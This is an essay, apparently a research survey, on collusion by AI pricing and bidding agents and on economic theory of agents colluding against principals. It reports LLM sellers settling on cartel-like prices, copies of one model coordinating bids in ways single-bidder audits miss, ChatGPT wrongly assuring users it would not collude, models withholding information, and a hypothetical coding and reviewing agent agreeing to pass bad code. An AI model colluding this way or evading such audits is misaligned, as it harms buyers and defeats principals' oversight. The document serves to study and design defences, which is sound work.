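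In 21 runs with each of two prompts, the agents generally settled above the competitive price. They charged more when the prompt repeated the importance of profit than when it mentioned that cheaper products usually sell more. With the profit prompt, profits came close to the maximum, and some agents charged more than 1.93.

The agents tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. To test whether the agents were trying to avoid price wars, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then charged slightly more, by 0.039 on average, which shows that this concern can help keep prices up.

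Firms could collude this way without meaning to. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to set prices would lead them to collude, it replied that it would not, and a cautious merchant might reasonably have believed this assurance.

Newer models show the same tendency, though not in every test. Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, but Tran and Yu's GPT-5.2 sellers usually didn't reach cartel-like prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two GPT-5-mini sellers told to value future profit priced 57% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for two sellers using an open DeepSeek model. GPT-5-mini sellers told to consider only current profit priced 29% below the competitive level.

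Agents can also divide up a market without talking. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms that remembered past rounds came to specialise in different goods, although they couldn't contact one another.

How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they chose a price each round after seeing the full record of past prices, including their rival's. In another setup, each agent saw only a summary of its own results, set the probability of charging each price, and kept those probabilities for 25 rounds. When both sellers used this setup, prices moved towards the competitive level.

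Someone trying to prevent collusion could therefore change the agents' setups, even if the agents never exchange messages. But firms normally choose their own setups and have little reason to pick one that lowers their profits. Mixing setups doesn't reliably solve the problem. In some mixed markets, one agent kept its price high while the other learned to charge slightly less, and both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that anyone auditing such agents has to examine how firms deploy them, as well as their prompts and models.

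### When competitors use the same model

Copies of one model may settle on the same high quote without any contact, since they share their training. Taking turns is harder, because both may decide to go first. But they could base the order on any public difference between the firms, such as which one the hospital lists first.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured how similarly copies of the same model bid in a simulated first-price auction. They tested twenty models from nineteen developers and gave each model three different prompts, as if three firms had deployed it. They then removed the part of each bid predictable from public information about what was for sale, and checked whether what was left of the copies' bids rose and fell together.

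The correlation between bids was 0.053 for two bidders using the same model and 0.0001 for bidders using different models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the bids move together perfectly. Both figures are for a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At higher temperatures, the correlation for bidders using the same model was close to zero. People trying to prevent collusion could therefore require a higher temperature, though this would also make the bids more erratic.

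A correlation of 0.053 is real but very weak. In this experiment, sharing a model did little to coordinate bids beyond what public information already explained. But public information can matter a great deal if it leads every copy to the same high price.

### Why price audits can miss coordination

Suppose honest cleaning firms quote $100,000 in half the months and $120,000 in the other half, depending on how busy they are. If two firms' quotes are independent, at least one is low in three months out of four, so the hospital pays an average of $105,000. Now suppose the firms' agents always quote the same amount, still choosing $100,000 half the time. The hospital pays an average of $110,000, but each firm's own record looks the same as an honest firm's.

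Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Bidders who share a source of randomness in advance can coordinate without exchanging messages, while each one's bids follow the same pattern as an honest bidder's, so an audit that examines one bidder at a time will flag them exactly as often as it flags honest bidders, no matter how many bids it examines.

Turn-taking doesn't give colluders the same protection. If the two agents took turns quoting $100,000, the hospital would always pay the lower price. Agents that take turns can make money only by quoting too much, which an audit of individual prices can detect.

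An auditor has to compare bidders with one another to find the coordination that Xu and colleagues describe. This worked well in their simulations, but real competitors' bids also move together for innocent reasons. For example, a rise in cleaners' wages would raise both firms' quotes.

Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids by 39 firms in Ethereum's block auctions over 24 days. They removed pairs that appeared to belong to the same operator, then looked for the lowest correlation threshold that would flag no more than 5% of the remaining pairs. That threshold was between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how strictly they removed related pairs. Collecting more bids did not lower it.

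By one estimate, five bidders could take 4.6% of the sellers' revenue while staying at the bottom of that range. But those bidders weren't language models, and the correlation between copies of a model was about a tenth as strong. The two sets of results show that audits can miss profitable coordination, but they don't show that firms using the same model are already profiting from it.

Since coordination and shared ownership can look alike, Xu and colleagues suggest counting a market's independent decision-makers. The Herfindahl index measures concentration by adding up the squares of the bidders' market shares, so ten equal bidders score 0.1. When they treated 40 bidding identities as separate in one day's data, the index was about 0.066, equivalent to 15 equal bidders. When they grouped the identities into 23 operators, it rose to 0.228, equivalent to between four and five equal bidders.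 The hospital could apply the same idea by asking each firm which model and pricing service it uses.

### One supplier for several competitors

Competing firms may also be linked through a company that recommends prices to all of them. The firms never have to contact one another, because this company already has their data and can recommend prices that suit them as a group. It may be able to do this while telling each firm very little, as in Sugaya and Wolitzky's analysis of intermediaries.

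A prominent American case involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, the Department of Justice's case targeted information-sharing as a way for competitors to coordinate. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' non-public data to set current rents, but would let RealPage train its models on such data if it was at least 12 months old.

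Experiments give some support to limiting the price data that agents can see. Two DeepSeek sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price when both could see each other's past prices, but only 7% more when just one could. The seller without the data kept its price steady and didn't follow its rival's attempts to raise prices, so the rival began to undercut it. GPT-5-mini sellers were less affected, and still charged 42% more than the competitive price when only one had the data.

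These experiments withheld data from one seller, whereas the proposed RealPage settlement would limit the data the software could use for every landlord. Landlords can also see many of their competitors' advertised rents without RealPage. And if they all use the same model, it may recommend similar rents from old data and public listings alone.

### Making collusion less profitable

Schroeder de Witt recommends limiting the damage from collusion when it isn't possible to remove every link between agents. One way is to lower the reserve price, which in a tender is the most the buyer will pay. Lowering the hospital's limit from $120,000 to $100,000 would halve what collusion could cost it.

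But a tighter limit doesn't make the agreement less stable. Undercutting still earns twice what a colluding firm expects to earn in a month, so the agents need no more patience than before. And if the hospital sets its limit too low and the work unexpectedly costs $105,000, no firm will bid.

Attracting more bidders makes collusion harder to sustain. In a turn-taking ring, the agent that has just won has the longest wait and so the most reason to cheat. To keep taking turns, it needs a discount factor of at least 0.62 with two bidders, 0.75 with three and 0.86 with five. Agents that bid every month may easily be that patient, but they also have to arrive at the plan. The difficulty of doing so may explain why the five-bidder markets in Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's experiment stayed competitive. Adding five copies of the same model may help less than adding five independent bidders.

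Mixing different kinds of agents can also help prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a language model and a Q-learning program never reached stable collusion, and their prices stayed within 8% of the competitive level. The language model tried to encourage high prices, but the program didn't respond. But two language models of different sizes colluded about as well as two of the same size, because the larger one held its price steady and the smaller one learned to follow. So a rule that only requires firms to use different models might achieve little.

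Telling two GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion had a larger effect, lowering their prices from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. But a firm would lose money by adding this instruction, and regulators might not be able to verify that it had done so.

Auction rules can also limit what a ring of colluding bidders gains by bidding dishonestly. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) considers a seller with several identical items and bidders who each want one. In the standard auction for this case, the highest bidders win and all pay the highest losing bid. A ring can therefore lower the price by having some of its members bid zero.

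In the proposed alternative, a program first guesses which bidders are colluding, using side information such as each firm's size. The auctioneer calculates a price from the bids of the presumed honest bidders. It sells to those among them who bid more than that price, choosing at random if there are too many, and then offers any remaining items to the presumed colluders at the same price.

If the program guesses correctly, the ring's bids can't change the price or the number of items left for its members. Honest bidders can't lower the price they pay either, because the calculation uses only lower bids from people who then can't win. So nobody gains by misstating what an item is worth to them.

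The program will sometimes guess wrong. If it mistakes a colluder for an honest bidder, the colluder can still lower the price by bidding less. But Kudva and colleagues find that mistaking honest bidders for colluders does more harm, because colluders can then crowd the honest bidders out of the remaining items.

In simulations with 110 bidders and ten items, revenue in the standard auction fell to 49% of what honest bidding would have produced when 90% of the bidders colluded and values were spread evenly. The new design kept at least 93% when the program labelled every bidder correctly. Even when it labelled bidders by coin toss, revenue, total welfare and the honest bidders' welfare each stayed at 80% or more of their normal level, whatever the share of colluders. With a less even spread of values, this minimum was 57%.

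The design's guarantees hold only if the program correctly identifies more honest bidders than there are items for sale. A hospital awarding one contract would need at least two honest bidders, so the design can't protect it if its only two bidders are colluding. Recruiting more firms would be a better remedy. Kudva and colleagues show that in the standard auction, adding one honest bidder per colluder makes the expected total value at least as high as it would have been without collusion, but this doesn't guarantee the seller a better price.

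## When a principal gains by keeping its own agents apart

Since the 1980s, economists have studied principals that employ all the agents, as the software company does. They mostly had employees in mind, but in their theory an agent is anyone who acts for a principal. Agents in this theory often collude through side contracts, which are private agreements about what they will do for each other or pay each other.

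### A contest between two agents

Suppose a company gives two agents, A and B, similar jobs. It can tell which did better but not how hard either worked, so it gives a prize of 10 to the better one. The effort of working lowers an agent's payoff by 4 and produces 12 for the company. If both work or both shirk, they tie, and each can expect half the prize. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's, then the company's.

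| | B works | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | 1, 1, 14 | 6, 0, 2 |
| **A shirks** | 0, 6, 2 | 5, 5, −10 |

If B works, A gets 1 by working and 0 by shirking. If B shirks, A gets 6 by working and 5 by shirking. Working is therefore dominant for A, and the same is true for B. But each gets 5 if both shirk and only 1 if both work, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. The company earns 14 if both work and loses 10 if both shirk.

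When the cleaning firms overcharge the hospital, the hospital loses only what they gain. In the contest, the agents gain 8 in total by shirking, while the company loses 24. A company that expected this would do better to cancel the contest, which would leave the agents with nothing. So the agents may be better off if the company can keep them apart, because they then get 1 each.

Talk alone won't make the agents shirk in a single contest, but a side payment can, even if neither agent promises to shirk. If the winner has to give the loser half the prize, each agent gets 5 whoever wins, so working only reduces its payoff by 4.

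If the contest repeats and each agent notices at once when the other has worked, they can also sustain an agreement to shirk without payments. An agent that breaks the agreement gains 1 now and loses 4 in every later round, so the agreement holds if the discount factor is at least 1/5. Two cleaning firms in the same position would need at least 1/2. The company could make breaking the agreement more tempting by raising the prize. With a prize of *W*, the agents need a discount factor of at least 1 − 8/*W*, or 0.6 if the prize is 20. But at that prize, the company earns only 4 when both work.

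The company could avoid this problem by paying each agent for its own work, if it could measure that work well enough. Contests are useful when it can't, or when the same luck affects both agents. Itoh (1991) explains in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* that a colleague's good result suggests that conditions were favourable, so the company should give an agent less credit for its own good result. A fixed prize also protects the agents, because the company has to pay it to one of them and so gains nothing by denying that the work was good.

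### When one agent checks another

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses a principal that relies on a supervisor to report on an agent. In one example, a worker makes parts, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. The company can't base pay on the true quality. If it can observe every payment between the worker and the engineer, it can give the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the company can safely pay the worker less after a bad report.

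Now suppose the worker and the engineer can make hidden payments to each other, and a bad report would cost the worker 100. An engineer on a fixed wage loses nothing by leaving out the faults, so a small favour from the worker may be enough to keep them out of the report. If the company paid the engineer 100 for a bad report, the worker could not offer anything better.

This fails too if the worker and the engineer can make a binding agreement before the work begins. Their combined pay no longer depends on the report, so the worker can shirk and the engineer can give the worker the 100 afterwards. If the company pays the engineer more than 100, the pair can profit by making faulty parts on purpose. Tirole concludes that in this extreme case the company can't get any information from the engineer, whatever it pays.

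The timing of the agreement therefore matters. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish agreements to misreport what a supervisor has already found from payments to a supervisor to stop monitoring. They find that the principal can sometimes ignore the risk of such payments.

The company can also do better if it eventually sees how good the parts were. It could then tie the engineer's pay to that outcome, which would give the engineer a reason to make the worker try harder. Tirole finds that hidden payments do no harm in one special case, where the outcome is the company's income and the engineer doesn't mind bearing all the risk, though most supervisors would mind.

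Favours can take forms other than money. Tirole cites studies of French workplaces by the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen usually sided with their workers and had less trouble on the shop floor as a result. A defence contractor may later hire an official who treated it well. The government may notice the hire but can't prove it was a reward, because the contractor can say it hired him for his talent.

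Since people who work together for years find it easier to exchange favours, Tirole suggests that organisations may want to keep some relationships short. They can move supervisors between departments or hire outside consultants. Anonymous review at academic journals has a similar effect, because it makes each review more like a single encounter. But a new supervisor knows less about the work, and consultants are expensive.

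### When the agents know something the company doesn't

A company can sometimes check what its agents tell it by asking them separately. Suppose a job costs each of two agents 4 on an easy day and 8 on a hard one. Both agents know which kind of day it is, but the company doesn't. It pays each 5 if both report an easy day, 9 if both report a hard one, and nothing if their reports differ.

On an easy day, honest agents earn 1 each. An agent that reports a hard day while its colleague is honest loses 4, because it does the work without pay. But if both report a hard day, each earns 5 and the company pays 8 more than it should.

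Communication is more dangerous here than in the contest. Once the agents have agreed to report a hard day, neither gains by breaking the agreement, so one message is enough, without side payments or repeated interaction. Separation is also less reliable, because an agent that expects its colleague to lie does best to tell the same lie.

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort developed much of the theory of collusion between agents with private information. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (2004) considers an agent that knows its own productivity and a supervisor that has some evidence about it. The principal can deal with both, or deal only with the supervisor and let the supervisor contract with the agent. Dealing with both would be at least as good for the principal if the two couldn't communicate, but both arrangements lead to the same outcome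 if they can collude.

### When side contracts help the principal

The company lost money on the contest partly because of how it paid the agents. Suppose it can measure their combined output and pays each agent 5 only if that output reaches 24.

| | Each agent's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 1 | 14 |
| Only one works | −4 for the one that works, 0 for the other | 12 |
| Both shirk | 0 | 0 |

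The company still earns 14 if both agents work, but now the agents prefer this outcome too. An agent loses 4 if it is the only one working, so a cautious agent might shirk if it can't contact its colleague. If they can talk, both have good reason to agree to work, and neither gains by breaking the agreement. Letting the agents talk therefore helps the company here, though it would ruin the contest.

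Under team pay, each agent may rely on the others to do the work if output also depends on luck or if many agents share the bonus. Itoh cites an argument by David Levine and Laura D'Andrea Tyson that colleagues can prevent this by putting pressure on anyone who shirks, because they can see it happening and lose money from it.

Side contracts can also let agents insure each other against bad luck. In *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, Varian (1989) shows that the effect on the principal depends on who can observe the luck. If the agents insure each other against results that the principal also sees, they make the principal worse off. Sharing the contest prize is an example, since the company deliberately made the agents' pay unequal to motivate them. But if agents cover each other's losses from misfortunes that only they can see, such as a family illness, the job becomes less risky and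 the principal can pay them less.

Varian's main example is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent to poor borrowers in groups of about five. Only two members could borrow at first, and the others' loans depended on whether those two repaid. Members pressed each other to pay and helped those in genuine difficulty. Varian cites a recovery rate of 98%, compared with 30 to 40% for conventional lenders in Bangladesh. The bank probably differed from those lenders in other ways, so group lending may not explain the whole gap.

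Bribes can undermine such a scheme. In Varian's model, each member wants a loan of 1, which a good borrower can turn into *V* and a bad one loses. The bank interviews one member at random and rejects the whole group if that member is bad. A bad borrower can offer the other members its entire loan to let it join, and they refuse only if *V* is more than 2. If the bank instead lends to members in turn and stops after a default, four good borrowers will refuse the bribe if *V* is more than about 1.33. The principal can therefore make bribes less attractive without preventing the agents from talking.

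### How shared luck changes the answer

Itoh's *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing* (1990) shows that agents' monetary side contracts never help the principal if the agents can't observe each other's effort. If they can observe it perfectly, side contracts can reduce what the principal must pay to get them to work.

According to Itoh, Holmström and Milgrom found in *Regulating trade among agents* (1990) that the principal's choice then depends on the correlation between the random parts of the agents' results. The principal should allow side contracts if the correlation is below some cut-off, but above it should forbid them and pay the agents partly by comparison with each other.

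The cut-off is easy to calculate for two identical agents whose pay rises steadily with their results. Let *s*² be the variance of each agent's result, which measures how much of it is luck, and let *r* be the correlation between the two results. If the company keeps the agents apart, it can subtract *r* times the colleague's result from each agent's score. This removes the luck they share and leaves a variance of (1 − *r*²)*s*².

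If the company allows side contracts, it pays the agents for their combined results and they split the money. Each agent's pay then depends on the average of two results, which has a variance of (1 + *r*)*s*²/2. Splitting the money would normally weaken each agent's reason to work, but agents that can observe each other's effort can agree to withhold a shirker's share.

The company has to pay agents more to accept more risk, so it prefers side contracts when

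(1 + *r*)/2 < 1 − *r*²,

which simplifies to *r* < ½. If the agents' luck is unrelated, comparing them removes none of the risk, while sharing halves the variance. If *r* is 0.8, comparing them leaves 36% of the variance and sharing leaves 90%. For example, two salespeople in the same town rise and fall with the local economy, so the company learns a lot by comparing them. It learns less by comparing salespeople in distant towns, who are better placed to insure each other.

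Itoh notes that if the agents know how hard each other worked and can't make side contracts, a company could in theory ask them for reports and design payments that achieve the ideal result, so side contracts help only in comparison with simpler pay schemes. Itoh defends this comparison by arguing that companies often can't specify effort precisely enough for a formal contract, while colleagues who see each other work can reach an informal understanding.

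Agents may also need to help each other. A contest discourages this, because an agent that improves its rival's work may lose the prize. It can even encourage sabotage, and for that reason Edward Lazear argued for a smaller gap between the winner's and loser's pay, according to Itoh's *Incentives to Help in Multi-agent Situations* (1991). Itoh found that a principal should choose either strict specialisation or substantial teamwork, so encouraging a little help can be worse than encouraging none.

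These results suggest when a principal should keep its agents apart:

| | Keep agents apart | Let agents cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Pay depends on | beating a colleague | joint results |
| Luck affects | both agents alike | each agent separately |
| Agents' knowledge of each other | is what the principal wants them to report | lets them prevent shirking that the principal can't see |
| Help from a colleague | adds little | adds a lot |

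These conditions can conflict. An engineer who understands a worker's job well is better at finding faults, but also better placed to help the worker hide them.

### How far this applies to AI teams

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this theory to systems in which one AI agent assigns tasks to others and combines their answers. The supervising agent doesn't see everything the others have read or how they reached their answers, and checking it all would remove much of the benefit of delegating. Rauba and colleagues accept that this lack of information does no harm if every agent reports truthfully and has the same goals, but they cite tests in which language models pursued conflicting goals and withheld information.

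The position paper by Rauba and colleagues has no experiments. They mention contests only as a question for future research, and they acknowledge that nobody has clearly defined what a contract with a language model would be. The analogy is also incomplete because a contest works only if the agents want the prize and find effort costly, and much of the case for side contracts assumes that agents dislike risk. Rauba and colleagues argue that it makes sense to treat language models as maximising something, because developers train them to optimise objectives. But this doesn't show that a model would shirk to save effort or accept lower pay for a safer job.

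Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, offers a way to compare the benefits and costs of communication without assuming that agents dislike work or risk. The net value of letting agents communicate is roughly

*k* − *χe* − *c*,

where *k* is the benefit of combining their information or coordinating their work, *e* is the harm that their coordination does to others, *χ* is the weight given to that harm, and *c* is the cost of the communication itself. If the harm falls on the principal that sets the rule, that principal has reason to count it in full, so *χ* is 1.

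Suppose letting the software company's coding and reviewing agents talk freely would bring a benefit of 10, cause harm of 8 and cost 1, for a net value of 1. A mediator that passes on only technical questions might reduce the benefit to 8 and the harm to 2 but raise the cost to 3. The net value would then be 3, so the mediator is worth having. Heydari recommends considering mediation when agents have a lot to coordinate and the risk of harmful collusion is high. If the risk is high but they have little to coordinate, the principal loses little by keeping them apart.

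Heydari notes that the benefit and the harm are hard to adjust separately because one channel can carry both useful and harmful messages. A company also can't use the formula to find out how large either one is. Heydari's simulation is about where to assign scarce human reviewers, so it doesn't test this advice.

### Restricting only part of the conversation

A company could let its agents discuss the task but not their evaluations, including scores, prizes and what they will report about each other. In the contest, an agent could still point out a mistake in the instructions but couldn't openly propose sharing the prize. This rule has a reasonable chance of working because agents who want to share a prize have to agree on a specific payment and make it, and the company can also try to block payments.

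The same rule would be useless against the agents that report whether a day is easy or hard. They could coordinate their lie just by saying "Today looks hard," which is a remark about the task. The company would do better to collect their reports before it lets them talk. The agents could still help each other with the work, although they might use the conversation to agree on tomorrow's reports.

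The software company could use the same order for code review. The reviewing agent would record its verdict before discussing the code with the coding agent, and could change it only by giving a reason. If the reviewer had misunderstood the code, the coding agent could correct the mistake, and the company could see what had changed. This wouldn't stop two agents that had agreed in advance to pass bad code.

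Changing partners lets agents keep talking freely but weakens their promises about the future. How often the company has to do this depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In the repeated contest, suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and the company splits up the pair after each round with probability *q*. If new partners don't know what happened before, the agents can sustain shirking as long as 0.95(1 − *q*) is at least 0.2. To prevent this, the company would have to split them up after about four rounds in five, which would also keep them from learning each other's strengths.

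A company can also give the agents less to bargain over. Tirole argues that this helps explain why organisations rely on impersonal rules. If a foreman can't approve an absence, workers have no reason to offer him favours for one, and the company can let them talk to him freely. But then the company can't use the foreman's knowledge of which absences are justified.

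## Why a restriction that hurts the restricted can be justified

A company that keeps its own agents apart bears the cost if the rule turns out to be a bad one. When the hospital stops the cleaning firms' agents from colluding, the firms bear the cost, because whatever the hospital saves comes out of their profits. The firms are entitled to ask why they should accept this, and the hospital's savings are a weak justification.

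Lawmakers have faced the same question about human sellers since at least 1890, when the United States banned price-fixing. Such bans deliberately keep sellers in a prisoner's dilemma they would pay to escape.

### When buyers gain more than sellers lose

Most moral rules help people out of such dilemmas. For example, a train passenger may prefer to leave a newspaper on the seat, but all the passengers prefer a clean train, so a rule against littering makes everyone better off. Heath (2007), in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, argues that competition does the reverse. He calls it an "institutionalized collective action problem", meaning that society sets up a situation in which competitors all end up worse off by pursuing their own interests. Society does this because it benefits other people.

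Heath takes an example from the film *Chariots of Fire*, in which British student runners have an understanding that nobody will train very hard. The most talented runner will probably win whether everyone trains or nobody does, so the agreement saves them all a lot of effort. But spectators see slower races, and film audiences side with the outsider who trains hard and wins. Like hard training, performance-enhancing drugs give each runner an advantage that the others have to match, but they damage the runners' health. Heath concludes that competition is healthy only if the benefits to everyone else exceed the competitors' losses.

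Price competition passes this test in a simple market. Suppose buyers will take *Q* units at a price of *P* = 16 − *Q*, and each unit costs the sellers 4 to make. Colluding sellers earn the most by charging 10, while competition drives the price down to 4. Buyers' surplus is the difference between what the goods are worth to buyers and what they pay. It is ½ × 6 × 6 = 18 at a price of 10 and ½ × 12 × 12 = 72 at a price of 4.

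| | Collusion | Competition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Units sold | 6 | 12 | +6 |
| Sellers' profit | 36 | 0 | −36 |
| Buyers' surplus | 18 | 72 | +54 |
| Total gain | 54 | 72 | +18 |

Of the 54 that buyers gain, 36 comes from the sellers' profit, because buyers pay 6 less for each of the 6 units they would have bought anyway. The other 18 comes from 6 extra units that are worth more to buyers than they cost to make but that nobody buys at the cartel's price.

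Pendergraft (2022), in *Game Theory*, makes the same point with an example of two ball-bearing makers, and gives it as one reason price-fixing is illegal. Heath adds that people throughout the economy learn from prices how scarce things are. A cartel's high price makes its product look scarcer than it is, so investors put money into making more of it and customers switch to substitutes they like less.

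The buyers gain enough from competition in this market that even someone who thinks a dollar matters more to the sellers than to the buyers should favour it, as long as they think it matters less than one and a half times as much. But if paraphrasing, monitoring and lost opportunities for honest cooperation together cost more than 18, the total gain with the restriction is lower than under collusion.

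Heath doesn't dismiss the sellers' loss. He draws on the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, who argues that competitors really do harm each other, and that this harm counts against their actions even if the wider benefits outweigh it. Heath admits that this position is tricky to defend, because it treats competitors partly as a means of benefiting other people.

### When money only changes hands

The same calculation doesn't help the hospital, because collusion over its cleaning contract moves $40,000 from the hospital to the firms and the wards get cleaned either way.

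The same is true of the earlier auction in which A values the object at 10 and B at 8. A ring lowers the price from 8 to 2, but A gets the object either way. A restriction could even reduce the total gain, since in the Amsterdam experiments the person who valued the object most won it less often when bids were sealed.

One response is that money matters more to a hospital than to a cleaning company. This may well be true, but the case for the restriction would then depend on who is buying. If a rich bank hired two struggling family firms to clean its offices, the same reasoning would support letting them collude.

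A better response is that a ban on rings can benefit A too, because without one the seller may never offer the object. Suppose the seller has to spend 5 on preparing it. If the seller expects the bidders to compete and the price to reach 8, it prepares the object and earns 3, and A earns 2. If it expects a ring to buy the object for 2, it doesn't prepare it, and everyone gets nothing. So before the seller decides, A should want a reliable ban on rings, even though A would still like to form a ring once the object is ready. The seller could also protect itself by setting a reserve price of 6, but only if it has a good idea of what the bidders can pay.

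Economists and lawyers have long disagreed about cases like these. Under a total welfare standard, a dollar of profit counts as much as a dollar saved by a buyer, so a ring that only moves money from buyers to sellers does no harm. Under a consumer welfare standard, the buyer's loss is enough to condemn it. Esposito and Pessina, in *How the Consumer Welfare Standard Solves the Monopoly Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quote a 2022 judgment in which the European Union's highest court called consumers' well-being "the ultimate objective warranting the intervention of competition law". The judgment shows that the court favors the consumer welfare standard, but sellers still need a reason to accept it.

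### Collusion as cheating

Perhaps the cleaning firms have no right to the $40,000. A firm may keep whatever it can earn by competing for the contract, even if the price is high because its rivals are worse. But the firm is entitled to the money because it competed, and firms that secretly agree on their quotes take the money without competing.

Goldwater (2024), in *Did Facebook Cheat?*, describes cheating as taking an unfair advantage that breaks the conditions of equality in a competition, and treats antitrust law as a large part of the rulebook for business. On this view, cheating is wrong because of how someone competes, whatever the result. An athlete who cheats and loses has still done wrong, and a baseball team may not cheat even if its victory would earn the league more money. If this is right, the hospital can object to collusion without showing that it reduces anyone's total gain.

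Goldwater's main case is Facebook's purchase of Instagram and WhatsApp, which the US Federal Trade Commission called a way to avoid competing with them. Both companies agreed to be bought, just as colluding agents agree to their plan. Goldwater replies that people who consent to a deal can still cheat others by making it, including rivals, users and companies that might have competed later. His argument fits price-fixing more easily than acquisitions, because an agreement to quote $120,000 doesn't improve the cleaning. A merger may lower costs or improve a product, so Goldwater has to explain why some mergers are fair.

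Legal scholars disagree about how serious a moral wrong cartels commit. *Cartel criminalization and the challenge of moral wrongfulness* (2013) examines how far cartels break moral norms against stealing, deception and cheating. *Why morality should be excluded from the cartel criminalisation debate* denies that price-fixing is morally equivalent to theft or fraud, because it requires neither force nor active deception. Price-fixing also spreads its harm thinly over many distant victims, although the total may exceed the cost of theft and fraud combined. British law originally made dishonesty part of its cartel offence but dropped this requirement in 2014.

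But cheating doesn't require deception. Goldwater borrows the example of a boss who openly undercounts his strokes at a company golf outing, knowing no employee will dare object. And if the hospital asks each firm to confirm that it set its quote independently, a firm that confirms a rigged quote is also lying.

The cheating argument is weaker against tacit collusion, which may not break any rule. Heath thinks businesses also have a duty not to "game" the rules by doing things the rules technically allow but were never meant to allow. A firm that chooses a pricing agent because it expects the agent to collude could be violating this duty. That accusation is much less plausible against a firm that doesn't know what its agent has learned, at least until someone tells it.

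The argument also doesn't explain why a rule is fair. Suppose the hospital's managers, as a favour to the firms, forbade any quote below $120,000. A firm that quoted $100,000 would break the rule, but nobody would think this made the rule good.

In *Consumer Welfare, Total Welfare and Economic Freedom*, Vanberg (2009) separates the choice of rules from the choices people make within them. Once a society has adopted market rules, officials should enforce them without asking whether each breach was efficient. But when citizens are choosing the rules, they need reasons that appeal to their common interests.

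Crowe and Jedličková (2016) combine the moral and economic arguments in *What's Wrong with Cartels?* They argue that cartels are wrong because they undermine open markets, which society relies on to solve an important coordination problem, and because this causes serious economic harm. This gives the hospital a good answer. Competitive tendering benefits society as a whole, which justifies rules to protect it, so a firm that breaks those rules is cheating even if its own ring only transfers money from one party to another.

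### Sellers who are also buyers

The cleaning firms benefit from these rules, partly because they are also buyers. They pay less for vans, detergent and insurance if their suppliers have to compete.

Esposito and Pessina argue that sellers therefore face a "Monopoly Prisoner's Dilemma", in which each would like to act as a monopolist while the others compete. In their example, Robinson Crusoe collects 10 units of water each day and Friday collects 10 coconuts. Each man's satisfaction is the square root of the product of his water and coconuts, so both want some of each.

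If both men bring all their goods to trade, each ends up with 5 of each good. But either man can hide 8 units of his own good to make it look scarce. If only Robinson does this, he ends up with 9 units of water and 5 coconuts, while Friday has 1 unit of water and 5 coconuts. If both do it, each keeps 9 of his own good and gets only 1 of the other's. Each cell lists Robinson's satisfaction and then Friday's.

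| | Friday is honest | Friday hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Robinson is honest** | 5, 5 | 2.2, 6.7 |
| **Robinson hides** | 6.7, 2.2 | 3, 3 |

Each man does better by hiding goods, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual honesty to mutual hiding. Esposito and Pessina introduce Robina, who has time to inspect one of the two men each day and may keep anything he has hidden. They subtract the average loss of 4 units and find that hiding is no longer better than honesty. The result is clearer if we average the satisfaction of being caught and of getting away with it. A man who hides now expects about 4.5 if the other is honest and 2 if the other hides too, compared with 5 and 2.2 if he is honest himself. Both men therefore have a selfish reason to invite Robina, although she may punish them.

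The sellers in the earlier market can face the same choice. Suppose two industries have the same costs and demand as before, and the people in each buy everything the other sells. Each group receives its own industry's profit plus the buyers' surplus from the other industry.

| | Other industry competes | Other industry colludes |
|---|---|---|
| **Own industry competes** | 72 | 18 |
| **Own industry colludes** | 108 | 54 |

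An industry earns 36 more by colluding, whether or not the other industry colludes, but each earns only 54 if both collude, compared with 72 if both compete. Banning collusion in both industries keeps the sellers within each industry in a prisoner's dilemma, but it gets the two industries out of a larger one between them.

This is the kind of reason Vanberg thinks citizens need, since he argues that they have little reason to welcome a policy that raises total welfare unless someone can tell them how they will benefit. But not every seller buys enough for the argument to work. If the people in one industry buy only a share *s* of the other's output, they lose 36 and gain 54*s* from the two bans, so they come out ahead only if *s* is more than two-thirds. People who sell a lot and buy little would still prefer to keep their cartel, even if that meant accepting the other one.

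Esposito and Pessina's model doesn't show how common such people are, because Robinson and Friday are identical and each buys everything the other offers for sale. Each is also the only seller of his product, so the model is about monopoly and doesn't include rivals who agree to stop competing.

For a ban to benefit everyone, collusion must also destroy value, not just transfer it. Suppose every firm gains 6 as a member of one bidding ring and loses 6 as a victim of another. A ban would leave each firm where it started, before counting the cost of enforcement. The general argument therefore applies to auctions only if rings do damage beyond moving money, such as discouraging people from selling or keeping the object from the bidder who values it most.

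### Whose loss an agent's score measures

Restricting communication to prevent collusion makes the restricted agents do worse by their own measures. Suppose the software company gives its coding and reviewing agents a point each whenever code passes review. If the company stops them from agreeing to pass bad code, both will score fewer points.

Lower scores for the agents aren't a reason to let them collude. The company created the points to get better code, so a restriction that lowers scores but improves the code gives the company what it wanted. An agent's score is a tool for its principal, and lowering it wrongs nobody unless the agent has interests of its own, which is a separate question.

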